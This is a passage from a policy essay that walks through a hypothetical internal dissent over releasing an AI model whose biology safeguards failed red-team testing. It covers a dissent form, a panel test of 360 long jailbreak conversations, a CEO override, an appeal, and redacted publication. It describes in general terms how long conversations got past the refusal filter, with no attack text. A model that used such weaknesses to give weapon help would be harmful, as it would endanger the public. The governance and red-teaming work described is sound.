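The evaluator first finishes her review of the tests. Colleagues can point out factual errors in her draft, much as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends for companies under outside audit. Once she signs the review, nobody, including her, may change it, and corrections go in a new document. US law gives the FDA's scientific reviews the same protection. A manager who thinks 40 conversations are too few can write that in a separate note, but can't change "the safeguards failed" to "more testing may be useful" in her review.

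The company's lawyers may object that her review creates evidence for a future lawsuit. They have a point, because if someone used the model to hurt people, the victims' lawyers would want to read it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) considers a similar worry about letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and suggests clear procedures for publishing findings, redacting sensitive details and handling legal demands for documents.

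Having no record is risky too, as NRC managers found after Davis-Besse. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that decision-makers can use a record to defend a reasonable decision that turns out badly, but not a decision to ignore a warning without a written reason. Lawyers can reasonably ask staff to stick to the facts and leave out accusations, but they shouldn't edit the findings.

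### The dissent form

The evaluator then fills in a form. Most of its fields come from the NRC form for DPOs, and one comes from the FDA procedure for urgent appeals.

| Entry | What the evaluator writes | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed position | "The biology safeguards are adequate for release" (safeguards report, page 12) | NRC |
| Objections | 1. The tests left out long conversations, where 9 of my 40 attempts succeeded. 2. They were all in English. 3. Nobody tested the model with its safeguards off, so we don't know how much a successful attacker would learn. | NRC |
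| Type of disagreement | Test method | FDA |
| Consequence if I am right and the company goes ahead | The model could help a novice make a biological weapon | NRC |
| Alternatives | Run at least 300 long conversations before launch, or launch without detailed biology answers | NRC |
| Urgency, severity, complexity | High, high, medium | NRC |
| Suggested panel members | Three names, all with experience of attacking filters | NRC and FDA |
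| What would change my mind | A success rate below 5% in a test whose rules we agree in advance | Adapted from McCaslin and colleagues |

Her third objection concerns a common gap in safety testing. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues found that companies rarely test a model both with and without its safeguards, and argued that either result alone can mislead (*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, 2025).

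McCaslin and colleagues ask companies to state what evidence would have changed their conclusions, and preferably to register it before testing. The last entry requires the same of the dissenter, so she can't demand a harder test if the first one goes against her.

If she fears reprisal, she can have a surrogate file the form and speak for her, as Hastings-Woodhouse recommends. Colleagues may still guess who wrote it.

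A written objection can also leak. The company can limit access to an open case, as the NRC does. But some people leak because they think nobody inside will listen, and a guaranteed answer within days gives them less reason to leak. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, the former OpenAI employee Saunders proposed that concerns also go to regulators or to an independent body with a duty to protect confidential information. That would give the evaluator an alternative to the press.

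### Screening for severity

A dissent manager, whose role is like that of the FDA's ombudsman, reads the form within one business day. The manager reports to the board and has no part in the launch. He or she checks whether the company has already answered the objection and judges how much harm would follow if it were correct. The manager rates the potential harm here as high, because a biological weapon could kill a great many people. If the rating had been low, the evaluator could have contested it. If she hadn't, the launch would have gone ahead, and the head of safeguards would have had to send her a short written answer.

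Some employees might file weak objections, or use the procedure to sabotage a product they dislike. To limit this risk, Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run but require increasingly senior approval to keep it halted. The imaginary company applies her idea to releases. Filing a dissent pauses the launch for one day, the dissent manager can extend the pause to 15 business days, and only the board can extend it further.

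The company also borrows two NRC rules. Nobody can repeat an objection without significant new information, and panels ignore a dissenter's motives. An objection that fails the screening takes up only a day of the company's time.

### The panel

The panel has a chair from another part of the company, an outside biosecurity specialist and one person from the evaluator's list. None of them worked on the disputed tests. Before any testing starts, the panel, the evaluator and the safeguards team agree on what counts as a harmful answer.

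Six testers then hold long conversations with the model. Each attempt takes about half an hour, so working six hours a day, together they make 360 attempts in five days. They get a harmful answer in 43 (12%), and the plausible range is now 9% to 16%. The evaluator's small trial gave too high a rate, but she was right that the safeguards fail to meet the company's limit.

She was apparently wrong about language. The testers succeeded in 29 of 240 attempts in English and 14 of 120 in other languages, which is almost the same rate. The panel agrees that the company should test the model with its safeguards off but estimates that this would take a month.

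Two members recommend postponing the release until engineers fix the filter. The third would release the model now if it refused all detailed questions about biology. Under the FDA procedure, a panel that can't agree must report its members' different opinions, and this panel does the same.

### The decision memo

The chief executive is the decision-maker and answers each point under her own name.

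| Point | Panel's finding | Chief executive's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Long conversations | 43 of 360 attempts succeeded, above the 5% limit | Accepted. The model will refuse detailed biology questions until a new test of the repaired filter shows a rate below 5%. |
| 2. Other languages | No worse than English | Rejected, for the panel's reason |
| 3. No test with safeguards off | A real gap that will take a month to fill | Accepted in part. We will assume the model is dangerous without safeguards and finish the test within 30 days of launch. |
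| Postponing the release | Two of three members in favour | Rejected. Blocking biology deals with the danger they found, and most customers don't need it. |

The last answer is an override because she goes against most of the panel. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend that the record name whoever overrides a warning and be written before anyone acts on the decision, and both rules would have helped with Tzield.

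The memo gives specific reasons, so a reader can find its weak point, which is that nobody has tested the new block on biology questions. A colleague could also file a dissent arguing that the block is too strict because vaccine researchers would lose useful answers.

### The appeal

The evaluator takes her appeal over the untested block to the board's safety committee, because everyone below the chief executive works for the person who made the decision. NASA's technical authorities are a precedent. They oversee missions separately from the programme's managers, with power that comes down from the agency's head, and guide formal dissents through the process, according to *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023).

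Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar route for concerns that outside evaluators raise. A senior employee responsible for safety would handle them first, then the board or another oversight body. Particularly serious concerns should eventually go to a government body if the company fails to deal with them.

Unlike the FDA's review board in the eteplirsen appeal, the company's committee can examine the technical question, so it needs its own expert adviser. The committee upholds the release on condition that the testers first spend a day attacking the new block. They repeat the 43 conversations that worked before and try 29 new ones, and all 72 fail. If one attack in 20 got through on average, the chance of all 72 failing would be about 2.5%. This is decent evidence that the block works, though real attackers will have more than a day to get around it.

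### Fitting the procedure into ten days

The table compares the example with the FDA's Procedure C for urgent appeals. All figures are in business days.

| Step | Example | Procedure C, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 1 | 5 |
| Appointing the panel | 1 | 5 |
| Panel's work | 7 | 35 |
| Decision | 2 | 5 |
| **Total before appeal** | **11** | **50** |
| Appeal | 4 | Separate procedure |

The company can't finish this process before the planned launch. The memo arrives one day late and the appeal ends five days late, so the release is delayed by a week. Procedure C could delay it by eight weeks. Even with a shorter panel review, the other steps could take 15 days.

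The NRC's 2026 targets, as reported by Nuclear News, come closer to fitting the launch schedule. The nearest equivalent to this dissent is a non-concurrence, because the release is still only a proposal. The target for a non-concurrence is 11 to 15 days, which would delay the launch by one to five days. The 21-day limit for a DPO would delay it by 11 days. The NRC's first two trials averaged 7.5 days, which would have avoided a delay, but a panel that reported that quickly here would have had time for perhaps half as many test conversations.

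Even a week's delay sometimes matters when a competitor is about to launch, as managers will point out, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance is right that differing views shouldn't consume disproportionate resources. But much of this delay comes from finishing the tests so late. In the sample text by McCaslin and colleagues, the evaluators have two weeks to discuss their results, ending ten days before the release. McCaslin and colleagues want companies to publish how long their staff had for this. If the evaluator had seen the test plan a month earlier, she could have objected to it before anyone set a launch date.

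### When a release should wait

How long a release should wait depends on how bad the harm could be and whether the company could undo it. A dissent rated high in the screening should always pause a release until the decision-maker has answered it in writing, because an answer after launch can't prevent the first harm. This usually delays the release by a few days at most.

Waiting for the appeal as well is harder to justify for a hosted model, which people can use only through the company's servers. If the dispute is about flattery or unreliable answers, the company can launch after the memo and withdraw the model if the appeal succeeds. OpenAI replaced its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. But in the biology example, the launch should wait for the appeal even though the model is hosted, because shutting the model down wouldn't take back instructions it had already given someone.

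Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can run a copy. Such a release should wait until the appeal is over and the company has finished every test the decision depends on. The chief executive's filter would be useless, because people running their own copies could leave it out. The test with the safeguards off would become the most important one, and a promise to finish it after launch would not be enough.

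McCaslin and colleagues note that publishing a model's weights is often irreversible. They ask developers who publish weights to predict how the model's capabilities might improve over the next 12 to 24 months, compared with three to six months for other models. A dissenter could therefore reasonably object to a release because of what other people will be able to do with the weights next year.

As a rough calculation, suppose the evaluator has a 21% chance of being right, a week's review would settle the question, and the delay causes a loss of C. If she is right, each week of use does harm H.

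- If the company would otherwise withdraw a faulty hosted model after a week, waiting prevents 0.21 × H on average. The delay is worth it if H is more than about 4.8 times C.
- If people would use published weights for two years, or 104 weeks, waiting prevents 0.21 × 104 × H, or about 22H. The delay is worth it if H is more than about a twentieth of C.

Steady weekly harm describes fraud better than biological weapons, where one successful attack could do more harm than any delay. Even so, the case for waiting is about 100 times stronger when the company can't withdraw the model.

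### Publishing the dispute without helping attackers

A full account of the dispute would teach attackers how to beat the filter. The NRC has handled a similar problem by mentioning a non-concurrence in a public paper and putting the objection and the answer in a non-public enclosure, as the NRC staff did with the reactor inspection programme. Rosenbacke and colleagues would likewise let an organisation withhold the contents of a record but never its existence. In their scheme, an outside supervisor reads the whole file, including the dissenters' names, and the public gets a summary. The company's summary might be:

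> An evaluator objected that the tests of our biology safeguards were too weak. A panel agreed in part. The chief executive released the model with detailed biology answers blocked, although two of the three panel members wanted to postpone the release.

This reveals nothing about the method of attack. The company can send the details to a government AI institute and publish the institute's comments, as McCaslin and colleagues suggest.

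Publication may also make companies more reluctant to share information. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives this as a risk of publicly criticising a company's safety arguments, although outside review should help counter the company's biases. Before it knows which disputes will embarrass it, the company should therefore commit to publishing summaries.

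### Reopening the decision

The memo also lists what would reopen the case. Testers will make 72 new attempts each week. The dissent manager must reopen the case within one business day if more than three succeed, or if an outsider shows that the block has failed. The company will switch off the model while the panel reviews the new evidence. This extends the NRC rule on new information.

The NRC directive also requires managers to set completion dates for any follow-up work and keep the dissenter informed of progress. The company does both for the test with the safeguards off, and it penalizes delay by keeping biology answers blocked until the test is finished. Sarepta had less reason to hurry with eteplirsen because it could sell the drug before completing the confirmatory trial.

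A company could follow all these steps and still ignore its dissenters. Barkett and colleagues warn that organisations can complete every safety process and still cause a disaster. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers argued against the launch in an emergency teleconference, and managers overruled them. Earlier flights had survived damage to the seals that failed on *Challenger*, and each success had made the next approval easier. An AI company could likewise get used to rejecting dissents if its last few releases had gone well.

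Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing how many decisions people challenged and how many changed as a result. They also warn against recording a challenge only after the decision, when it can no longer affect the outcome. The example would count as one challenge and one change, because the company blocked biology answers before the launch. But a company could raise its count with trivial changes, so someone outside it should read a sample of the files and check the dates.
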